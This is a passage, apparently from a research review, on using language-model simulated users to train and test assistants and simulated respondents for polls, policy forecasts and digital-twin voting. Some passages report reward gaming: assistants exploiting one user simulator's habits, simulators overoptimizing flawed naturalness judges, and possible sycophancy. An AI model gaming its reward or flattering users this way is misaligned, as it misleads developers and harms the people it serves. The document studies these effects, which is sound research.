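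Using a larger, newer model for the persona version raised the WildBench figure only to 63.3%, an increase within the margin of error. Using a larger model for the fine-tuned user raised it from 68.4% to 75.0%. These results on personas and size come only from automated judges. WildBench draws on the same source as the fine-tuning data, which may favor the fine-tuned user, but this overlap can't explain the result with people.

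The fine-tuned simulated user had its largest advantage over the simplest role-playing one in creative writing, role play and editing. The two did not differ significantly in mathematics and coding, probably because success there depends more on solving the problem than on handling the user. Developers can therefore accept a less realistic simulated user when training a coding assistant than when training an editing assistant.

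### How errors accumulate over a conversation

An unrealistic reaction early in a conversation changes everything after it. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a limit on the damage. Let δ be the difference between the real and simulated distributions of the user's next message, added up over all possible messages, and *R* the largest reward available in one turn. If δ is the same at every turn, the total reward in a real conversation of *H* turns differs from the simulated total by at most

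*R* × δ × *H*(*H* + 1)/2.

In a conversation of *H* turns, an error at the first turn counts *H* times because it can affect every turn, while one at the last turn counts once. In the worst case, the loss is 15*R*δ for five turns and 55*R*δ for ten, so doubling the length nearly quadruples it, though actual losses may be far smaller. As expected, when Suh and colleagues tested two of their assistants with the fine-tuned user, the gap between the assistants widened as conversations got longer. With a role-playing user, it stayed about the same.

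Wang and colleagues also trained a small assistant, Gemma-3-4B, to edit documents and to tutor students in mathematics:

| Training | Overlap of the final document with the target text (0–100) | Correct mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Fixed records of conversations | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Conversations with a prompted simulated user | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Conversations with a calibrated simulated user | 34.6 | 91.5% |

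On editing, training the assistant with the prompted user produced worse results than no training. The reward depended only on the final document or answer, not on the simulated user's opinion of the assistant, so simulating the user's behavior poorly was enough to do harm. Wang and colleagues attribute the harm to simulated users that accept bad edits or give away the right answer, which the assistant then learns to rely on.

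The calibrated simulated user did better, but it had learned from conversations in which a larger language model, not a person, played the user. The experiment is good evidence that a poor simulated user can make an assistant worse, but it provides little evidence about whether human data would prevent this.

An assistant can also learn patterns specific to one simulated user, which *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls "user-simulator hacking". In its experiment, one agent (an assistant that carries out tasks with software tools) trained with a simulated user at a temperature of 0.1, where the user's wording hardly varies, and another trained with the same simulated user at 1.0. The first agent earned higher rewards in training but did worse with other simulated users.

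### Simulated users as evaluators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much simulated users distort test results. It used τ-bench, a popular benchmark in which an agent serves airline and shop customers, who are normally played by a language model. For this study, 451 people played the customers in 165 tasks, and 31 simulated users attempted the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

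The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most general-purpose models made the tasks easier than people did. They gave all the relevant details at once, stayed polite and rarely complained. For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. On a 0-to-100 index combining behavior, task outcomes and ratings, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

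GPT-5.1 also rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, about 55% of the scale, but was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete. Developers can't avoid the problem by relying on the benchmark's automatic score, which checks whether the agent made the right changes to a database. People considered 70.6% of the tasks it marked as failed successful, and 33% of those it marked as passed unsuccessful or only partly successful.

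Inflated success rates matter most when an agent has to meet a fixed standard. If a company requires 75% success before launch, it might release an agent that succeeds with only 64% of real customers. The ranking of agents stays the same if every agent's success rate is inflated equally. But an agent that is bad at asking for missing information benefits more from simulated users who volunteer everything, so it could rank above a better one. Zhou and colleagues paid participants to act out a customer's instructions, so the gap may be different for customers with real problems.

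*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap. Its GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82 to 84% of the time when three frontier models acted as users. The paper's figure for human users is 63.6%, the same as Zhou and colleagues' result for the older GPT-5.2 agent. If the figure comes from that study, part of the larger gap is due to the better agent.

Sometimes an unrealistic simulated user makes little difference. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), a robot control system asks the user to clarify which object to find. It succeeded in 27 of 50 tasks with a person and 29 with a simulated user, although the person's answers averaged 4 words and the simulated ones 30. The user only had to supply a fact, and the few extra failures with the person came mainly from answers that didn't fully identify the object. With 50 tasks, the test could have missed a difference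 of several percentage points.

A simulation's design can rule out the result a developer wants to measure. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulated user with an assigned goal cannot decide against it. A shop could use simulated customers assigned to buy something to test whether its assistant processes orders correctly, but not whether the assistant persuades anyone to buy.

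### Measured and predicted harms

| Harm | Evidence | Tested with people? |
|---|---|---|
| Training brings users no clear benefit | Suh and colleagues, simplest role-playing user | Yes |
| Tests overstate how well an agent works | Zhou and colleagues | Yes |
| The assistant adapts to one simulation's habits | *LOGIGEN*; Suh and colleagues | Partly; mostly with other simulated users |
| Training makes the assistant worse | Wang and colleagues, document editing | No, automatic score |
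| The assistant becomes more sycophantic | Indirect | No |
| Outputs become less diverse and neglect minority preferences | Indirect | No |

Training on simulated users could plausibly make assistants sycophantic, but the evidence is incomplete. Simulated users rate agents too highly, but a constant error doesn't affect comparisons between replies. To encourage sycophancy, they would have to overrate flattering replies in particular. *PRISM-X* found that assistants responded differently to flattery from simulated users than to flattery from people, which is a warning sign, but those assistants had not been trained on simulated feedback.

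Sycophancy may also have causes other than simulated feedback. ELEPHANT, an earlier study summarized in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), found that 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. It also found that existing preference datasets rewarded such behavior. Isolating the effect of simulation would require training matching assistants, one on human feedback and one on simulated feedback, and comparing how often each endorses a user's mistake.

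Models can also lose diversity for a reason unrelated to simulation. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) attributes the loss to the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point during training, because this penalty gives majority opinions too much weight.

A small example shows why simulated labels could make this worse. Suppose 70% of users prefer short replies and 30% prefer long ones. A reward model fitted to their choices gives short replies an advantage of ln(70/30) = 0.85. If the penalty has strength β, training multiplies the odds of a short reply by

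e^(advantage/β).

Suppose the assistant starts out writing short and long replies equally often:

| Labels favoring short replies | Short replies after training, β = 1 | Short replies after training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (people) | 70% | 84% |
| 98% (simulated) | 98% | 99.96% |

With human labels and the weaker penalty, the assistant writes too few long replies. With simulated labels that nearly always follow the majority, it writes almost none. GPT-4o's repeated choices have been even more one-sided than these labels. A labeler that estimates the share of people who would prefer each reply might preserve more of the minority's influence, since models describe distributions better than they sample from them. But the size of the effect on a real assistant is still a prediction.

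Using several different models as labelers might help too. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) found that fine-tuning on synthetic text from diverse sources can preserve more of the variety in a model's outputs. They studied training text rather than preference labels, so their evidence is only indirect.

### Simulated users trained on human conversations

Suh and colleagues' study is the best evidence for this remedy because people judged the resulting assistants. Two research groups at large AI companies have since reported similar methods. At Meta, Phan and colleagues trained a simulated user on human conversations, users' explanations of why they sent each message, and 13 difficult behaviors, such as changing the requirements midway. Agents trained with this simulated user did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with nine other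 simulated users.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues at Google, 2026) describes a simulated user that also rates the assistant. Before each message, it writes a private reaction and gives the assistant a score from 1 to 5. On 909 conversations in which real users had rated the assistant, the simulated ratings correlated 0.38 to 0.40 with the real ones, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted models of the same sizes. If a correlation of 0.4 also held among candidate replies, choosing the reply with the highest simulated rating out of 16 would raise real users' ratings by an average of 0.7 standard deviations.

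Training with the simulated user raised the share of WildBench requirements the assistant met from 28.8% to 41.4%, only slightly above the 39.8% reached by training with a prompted user and a separate judge. The main advantage was that doing without the separate judge cut the computation by more than half. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred the private reactions in the training data from the conversations, so the simulated user learned another model's guesses about what people thought.

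Training on human conversations doesn't guarantee realism in a new setting. Zhou and colleagues tested four models specialized for simulating users or human-like behavior, and all four scored below the best general-purpose models. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. They think these models have trouble following complex role instructions. The fine-tuned user in Suh and colleagues' study did much better, probably because it was simulating the kind of open-ended conversation it had been trained on. Prompting isn't a reliable substitute for training. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings, some of its behavior became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

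Training a simulated user can also lead to overoptimization:

- *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes a simulated user that became easier to tell from real ones because it was optimizing a flawed measure of naturalness. Retraining the model that measures naturalness as the simulated user changed prevented this.
- Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, rewarded replies that a language model couldn't tell from a real user's. They capped the reward after early versions learned to seem more human to the judge than the real replies did. Even with the cap, people who saw a real and a simulated chat reply picked the simulated one as human 57% of the time.
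- Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, trained a model on written criticism as well as scores. Its average result on ten simulation tasks was 36% higher than its base model's. With scores alone, the model became worse at keeping secrets, which a simulated user must do if it is not supposed to reveal everything at once.

A simulated reply can pass for human without being typical of what people say. If every simulated user made the same believable complaint, each message could fool a judge, but the assistant's training would leave out the other complaints people have.

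### Cross-simulator tests and human checks

A developer can test an assistant with simulated users it didn't train with. Suh and colleagues' scores, from 0 to 100, show what this can reveal:

| Tested with | Initial assistant | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned user, based on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

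The role-playing user doesn't distinguish between the two trained assistants. Both fine-tuned users correctly put the third assistant ahead, but they also score the second 12 points above the initial one, where people saw no clear improvement. The judges that produced these scores also supplied the training rewards, so part of the improvement may come from learning to score well with those judges. Cross-simulator tests are useful for rejecting an assistant that works with only one simulated user, but passing them doesn't establish that people will like an assistant, especially if the simulated users or the judges share the same flaws.

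A developer needs human judgments to confirm that people prefer a new version. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases. The number of judgments needed depends on the smallest preference the developer wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting that people prefer the new version in 58% of comparisons, a developer needs about 300 independent comparisons. Detecting a preference of 55% takes about 780, and 52% takes about 4,900. Several comparisons by the same person provide less information than the same number by different people.

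The checks have to use the assistant's current outputs, because labels collected before training can't measure flattery it has learned since. Comparing each version only with the previous one can also miss a slow decline. In the flattery example, the true value falls by 0.16 between the early and middle stages, a drop that a small check could miss. By the late stage, the assistant is a full point worse than before training. A developer who also compares each version with a fixed earlier one is more likely to notice the decline in time, and can go back to the last version that people preferred.

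## Public policy and political representation

People can stop using an AI assistant they dislike, but they can't opt out of a tax or a speed limit. A government can use simulated answers to estimate how many people support such a policy or to forecast how people will behave under it. In the most ambitious proposals, a digital twin votes on a citizen's behalf.

| Use | What has to match | How closely | Human reference |
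|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating support | The share in favor, overall and among the people most affected | The error must be small compared with the distance from 50% | A survey |
| Forecasting behavior | What people do under the policy, in each group that faces different constraints | The error must be too small to change the decision | Records of behavior under similar policies |
| Choosing for a citizen | Her own choice on each question | Errors must be rare, and about as common among supporters as among opponents | Her own choices |

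### Close decisions

Suppose a simulation puts support for a policy at 53%, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. If there is no other information about support, the chance that most people oppose the policy is about 27%. If the 53% came from a random poll of 1,000 people instead, the chance would be about 3%.

| Estimated support | Chance of no real majority, simulation | Chance of no real majority, poll of 1,000 |
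|---|---|---|
| 51% | 42% | 26% |
| 53% | 27% | 3% |
| 55% | 16% | less than 0.1% |
| 60% | 2% | almost none |

The simulation would have to show 59.5% support to be as convincing as a poll showing 53%. This is consistent with the earlier conversion, in which a simulation with a 5-point bias is as informative as a poll of about 100 random respondents.

Real polls are also less accurate than the last column suggests, because pollsters have to adjust for the people who don't answer. In 2016, Nate Cohn of the New York Times gave five pollsters the same raw data, and their results differed by up to 5 points. If a poll's total error has a standard deviation of 3 points, a result of 53% has a 16% chance of being on the wrong side of 50%.

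A ministry that relies on one model for many decisions can repeat the same error across them. If the model overstates support for environmental policies by 5 points, every environmental proposal with real support between 45% and 50% will appear to have a majority.

Some evidence is more favorable to simulation. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* describes a comparison led by the London School of Economics and supported by Electric Twin, a company that sells synthetic data. The study used 7,755 participants from seven sampling services, and the simulated results could fall within the range of the seven services' results. But some of those services recruited people through Facebook and Instagram, and when imperfect samples differ widely, a simulation can easily fall within their range. If the seven estimates ran from 46% to 56%, for example,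 a simulated result within that range could still be wrong about the majority.

### The people a policy affects most

Suppose a city wants to ban wood stoves, which a tenth of its households use for heating. The ban has the support of 35% of stove owners and 55% of everyone else, so 53% overall. A simulation predicts 55% for both groups. Its total is only 2 points too high, since

error in the total = group's share of the population × error for the group = 0.1 × 20.

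The city would conclude that most stove owners accept the ban, although nearly two thirds of them don't.

Comparing the total with a real poll of 1,000 people would probably not reveal the mistake, because a 2-point difference is barely larger than the poll's typical error of 1.6 points. The same poll would include about 100 stove owners, for whom the typical error is 4.8 points, so a 20-point difference would be obvious. The city can therefore find this error without collecting more data, but only if it looks at the stove owners separately. To check a much smaller group, it would have to recruit extra people from that group.

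Simulated respondents also tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal, according to *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center analysis (Smith, 2026). In the stove example, such a simulation might show almost no support for the ban among stove owners, when a third of them favor it.

Mother Jones' *Polling has an AI respondent problem* (2026) describes a finding by Angelina Wang, an AI researcher at Cornell, that simulated members of marginalized groups tended to answer as outsiders imagine those groups would. A government that consults simulated members of a minority may therefore hear what the majority thinks the minority wants.

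### Simulated polls in public

In March 2026, the news site Axios cited a finding that most people trust their doctors and nurses. According to New Statesman (2026), the finding came from Aaru, a New York start-up that simulates people's answers. Readers had no way to know that the answers were simulated until Axios later added an editor's note. The documented mistake was the missing label, and the finding itself may have been right.

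For *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026), Karpas interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, whose team studied when political parties can use simulated focus groups. Qualtrics, a large survey company, now lets clients combine simulated and human respondents on one platform, according to FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026).

FiftyPlusOne averages polls and has decided to leave out simulated ones, for which there is a good statistical reason. Averaging helps when polls have different errors, but simulated polls based on similar models may all have the same one. Models may also have learned from earlier polls, in which case the average would count old human answers as new evidence.

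The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters, amended its rules in June 2026. Under *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), only human beings count as respondents, and researchers should not use words such as "poll" or "survey" for data that AI created. A researcher who publishes results that include simulated answers must:

- explain how the answers were generated;
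- state clearly that not all participants were human, if the sample mixes the two;
- report the number of human responses;
- acknowledge the limitations of the AI tools.

These rules would have required a label on the Aaru figure. They only require honesty about the method, so a simulated result can satisfy all of them and still be 10 points off. *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), from a separate AAPOR task force, proposes principles for evaluating AI tools.

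Disclosure rules also don't stop deliberate deception. Rothschild (2026) reports in *Synthetic everything is warping America* that a polling firm confessed in August to faking survey results in two prominent election races and then called the operation a social experiment. Faking a poll doesn't require a language model, but a model can produce thousands of plausible individual answers to support a false total.

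### How opinions change after a debate

A government may also want to know what people would think of a policy after hearing the arguments. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, tested whether simulated respondents change their minds as people do. They used data from America in One Room, a 2019 event where 526 registered US voters read balanced briefings and discussed five policy areas. The voters answered the same questions before and after.

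Wali and Tayyab gave models each voter's party and 12 other facts, such as age and income. The models answered each question once without the briefing and once with it. Five questions were about "those people", meaning supporters of the other party, for example whether they were thinking clearly. The table shows the average change on a scale from 0 to 10, where a positive number generally means more hostility.

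| | Change in hostility | What a government might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.21 | Deliberation slightly reduces hostility |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | Deliberation makes hostility worse |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | Deliberation works very well |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | Deliberation works very well |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | Deliberation works very well |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | Deliberation has no effect |

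Real Democrats, Republicans and independents all became less hostile, but GPT-5.1's simulated versions of them all became more hostile. On 12 of the 47 policy questions, the simulated answers shifted in the opposite direction from real people's.

In another test, Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility fell by 0.75 points for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times the change among people who had spent the event discussing politics. Wali and Tayyab conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's partisan stereotypes. The result also suggests that more than half of Gemini's apparent change after the briefings may have nothing to do with their arguments, since unrelated articles also lowered its hostility. Tests of persuasive messages on simulated respondents should therefore include an irrelevant text of similar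 length for comparison.

The comparison with people somewhat disadvantages the models because the voters also took part in moderated discussions and heard from competing experts, while the simulated respondents in the main test only read. The models may also have misinterpreted the phrase "those people." When the questions named the party, Gemini's change for the opposing party was −0.34, fairly close to the human change, although this version left out independents. GPT-5.1's change was still in the wrong direction, at +0.24.

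Letting the simulated respondents also see one another's views didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction on one of the five questions, down from four, but Gemini's exaggeration grew from 6.5 times the human change to 18 times. Wali and Tayyab recommend holding a small deliberation with real people first and testing the model against it. They would reject a model that moves in the wrong direction on questions about political identity, and scale down the results of one that exaggerates. The evidence comes from one event in one country, so a model that passed the same test might still fail on a different topic elsewhere, such as pension reform in France.

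### What people say and what they do

A policy's success depends on what people do once it is in force. In the example of the electricity supplier's charging tariff, a household can easily say yes in a survey, but changing when it charges its car is somewhat inconvenient. Kutzner and colleagues note that people overstate what they would pay for things, and that the gap between intentions and behavior widens when the behavior is demanding.

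Suppose 60% of households say they would shift their charging, but only half of those do. A simulation that reproduces the survey perfectly would then overestimate the real shift of 30% by 30 percentage points. Kutzner and colleagues expect models, at best, to simulate people as if they did what they said. In Choi and colleagues' data on misinformation, for example, simulated respondents who believed a claim were almost always willing to share it, whereas belief and willingness to share were only moderately linked among real people.

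A simulation can predict behavior correctly and still mislead the supplier about how to change it. Suppose only 30% of simulated households intend to shift their charging, but all of them do, so the forecast matches the real share of 30%. The supplier then considers an advertising campaign that raises the share of households who intend to shift by 10 points. The simulation predicts that the share who actually shift will also rise by 10 points, but in reality only half of the additional households follow through, so it rises by 5. A supplier testing a campaign therefore has to check the relation between intentions and behavior as well as the behavior itself.

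The relation can also differ between types of household. A poor household may need the saving more than a rich one but have less control over when it can charge, so the supplier should check each type separately.

### Two policy simulations

Torkayesh, Offermann and colleagues (2026), in *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents*, simulated how German support for ending sales of new combustion-engine cars might develop. They surveyed 514 people in 2025 and used GPT-4o mini to build a simulated respondent from each person's answers. These simulated respondents rated from 1 to 6 how likely they would be to vote for a party that supports the policy, then updated their ratings over 16 simulated quarters. Each quarter, they saw their own recent answers and the current levels of support in their state and in Germany. Some versions of the simulation also included news events.

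Without news events, support moved strongly toward the maximum of 6, but how strongly depended on details that should not matter. With a neutral summary, most simulated respondents who had started in the middle ended at 6 when the prompts were in German, but spread out between 4 and 6 when the prompts were in English. One respondent stayed at 6 throughout when the summary emphasized the climate, but fell to 4 in the third round when it was neutral.

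The simulation starts from real answers, so the accuracy of its first distribution is no evidence that the later changes are accurate. Torkayesh and colleagues compare the later rounds with the starting point and with other versions of the simulation, which shows how the model behaves but doesn't test whether Germans will behave the same way. More than half of the simulated period is still in the future. The feedback between rounds is another reason for caution. Any tendency to agree raises the reported support, which may then persuade the simulated respondents to agree even more. A ministry could use the simulation to think of events that might affect support, but not to predict the level of support in 2028.

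Other researchers give simulation a smaller role and make more use of human judgments. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, looked for combinations of measures against harms such as political manipulation with generative AI. Ordinary people had suggested 31 measures against this harm, which can be combined in more than 2 billion ways. For each combination it considers, the method has a language model rewrite short stories about the harm as if the measures were in force. A model trained to match ordinary people's ratings then scores how severe and widespread the harm in the story is. The total score for a combination is

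α × reduction in harm − β × cost + γ × public support.

Real people rated their support for each measure, and the research team estimated the costs. An algorithm searches for combinations with high scores.

The human reference is people's ratings of stories, so the simulation can estimate only how effective the measures seem. A measure that sounds reassuring but doesn't work can still score well. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this and intend the method to help choose which policies to evaluate properly. The weights α, β and γ also strongly affect the result. With equal weights, the search selected only a few cheap and popular measures, while emphasizing harm reduction produced a long and varied list. Choosing the weights is a political decision, which the simulation can't make more objective.

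### Augmented democracy

In 2018, César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", in which software agents help citizens take part in far more decisions than they could study themselves. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) argues for the idea. Voters now choose between parties that each offer a bundle of policies, and few people agree with everything in the bundle. They could vote on each policy separately, but most people don't have time to read hundreds of proposals. A digital twin that knows a citizen's views could read the proposals for her.

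Gudiño-Rosero, Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo tested the idea on data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the programs of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned language models on half of the volunteers and predicted the choices of the other half from facts such as political orientation, age and education. The four best models were right 69 to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

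The models were more accurate in 21 of 24 comparisons with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's policies and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. When both policies came from the same candidate's program, the rule could not make a prediction, but the models were right 65 to 77% of the time.

These results don't show that the twins represent individuals. The models learned from other volunteers' choices among the same 67 policies. Like reward models, they may therefore score well just by predicting what most people prefer, even though they predict choices better than party lines do.

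Even at 77% accuracy, a twin that voted on ten questions would get 2.3 of them wrong on average, and it would get all ten right only about 7% of the time. Many of these errors may cancel out in the total. Suppose 53% of citizens support a measure and the twins are right for 77% of people on each side. The twins' vote is then

0.53 × 0.77 + 0.47 × 0.23 = 51.6%

in favor, so the measure still passes. But if the twins are right for 70% of supporters and 80% of opponents, the vote is

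0.53 × 0.70 + 0.47 × 0.20 = 46.5%,

and the measure fails, although the twins' average accuracy is still 75%.

Unequal accuracy across groups is a realistic concern. All six language models in the Brazilian study were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and more accurate for people with a college education than for those without, even when the researchers balanced the groups in the training data. For some models, swapping the order of the two policies also often changed the prediction.

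Newer methods have not removed the problem. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss parliamentary candidates on 48 of the candidate's answers to policy questions. They rewarded each model for reasoning its way to the candidate's answer. On 12 new yes-or-no questions, the best method's macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to each possible answer, was 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. For 21 ordinary Americans, whose questions had three possible answers, the best score was 45%, compared with 33% for guessing. The models of the Swiss candidates were also more conservative on average than the candidates themselves, and a shared error of this kind can change the result of a vote.

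Predictions were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. Gudiño-Rosero and his colleagues measured each policy's popularity by how often people chose it over another. They then asked how much of the variation in popularity among all 267 volunteers they could explain from a smaller sample:

- With 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, the sample alone explained about 30%. Adding predicted choices for other volunteers raised this to about 75%.
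- With 25%, or about 67 people, the predictions still added 7 to 10 percentage points.

They consider the predictions effective for samples below about 30%. The large gain at 5% makes sense, because a sample that size has only 13 people. Each policy then appears in only about 13 comparisons, and its measured popularity has a typical error of 14 points. A model can reduce this noise by using information about similar policies. But the whole population in this study was 267 volunteers, so the percentages do not carry over to a country. A national poll of 1,000 people covers a tiny fraction of the population but already has a small sampling error, so the predictions can improve it much less.

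Gudiño-Rosero and his colleagues used models available by 2024 and wrote that language models were not ready for full augmented democracy. Better models could be more accurate, but some critics object to augmented democracy for reasons other than accuracy.

### Consent and accountability

Even a digital twin that predicted a citizen's votes perfectly would be voting without asking her. In an essay published in The Straits Times as *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling*, Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht argue that public opinion matters only insofar as it summarizes what actual people believe. James Bisbee, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, told Mother Jones that there is something fundamentally wrong with studying people using simulated ones. All three were discussing surveys, but the objection is stronger for votes, because a vote helps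 authorize a decision as well as indicating preferences.

Under AAPOR's rules, survey respondents can refuse to take part, stop at any time or skip any question. People have none of these choices when a model predicts their answers from their profiles. Kutzner and colleagues similarly accept simulating an identifiable person only if that person has consented to the use of their data.

Consent is easier to obtain for some kinds of augmentation than for others. A system can predict further choices by people who have already taken part, and they can give permission when they sign up. It can also use facts such as age and education to predict the choices of people who never took part. In the Brazilian study, the gains for small samples came from this second kind of prediction. All the volunteers there had made choices, so the researchers could check the predictions. In a real vote, the system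 would count people who had neither expressed a view nor agreed to let anyone infer it.

Accountability is a separate problem. Voters can ask an elected representative to explain a decision, and they can vote her out. If thousands of digital twins approve a harmful law, citizens can say that they didn't choose it, officials can say that they followed the vote, and the company that built the model was never elected. Gudiño-Rosero and his colleagues concede that nobody has a good explanation of why a model selects one policy over another, and that companies could manipulate models whose training data are secret. Barnett and colleagues conclude that simulations should support decision-makers in early planning and never replace them.

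Defenders of augmented democracy can reasonably reply that elected representatives also vote on hundreds of bills without asking their constituents, who often disagree with them. In Gudiño-Rosero's version, each citizen controls her own twin. She could inspect its votes, overrule them or withdraw her permission, which is more control than she has over a member of parliament. This version also has many competing models, which makes it harder for one company to capture the system.

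This answers much of the objection for people who choose to have a twin, but it isn't clear how many would. In a 2019 survey of 2,576 people in eight European countries, 25% favored letting AI make important decisions about running their country. Support in elections has been lower. In Tama City, near Tokyo, a candidate who promised government by AI received 4,013 votes for mayor in 2018 and 516 in 2022. If few people sign up, the twins represent an unusual minority, and filling in everyone else's views raises the problem of consent again.

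In a more modest version, the twin would recommend a vote and the citizen would confirm or correct it. Accuracy of 77% might then be good enough if she could tell which two or three of the ten recommendations were wrong. But she would have to read the proposals to do that, and skipping them is how the twin saves her time.
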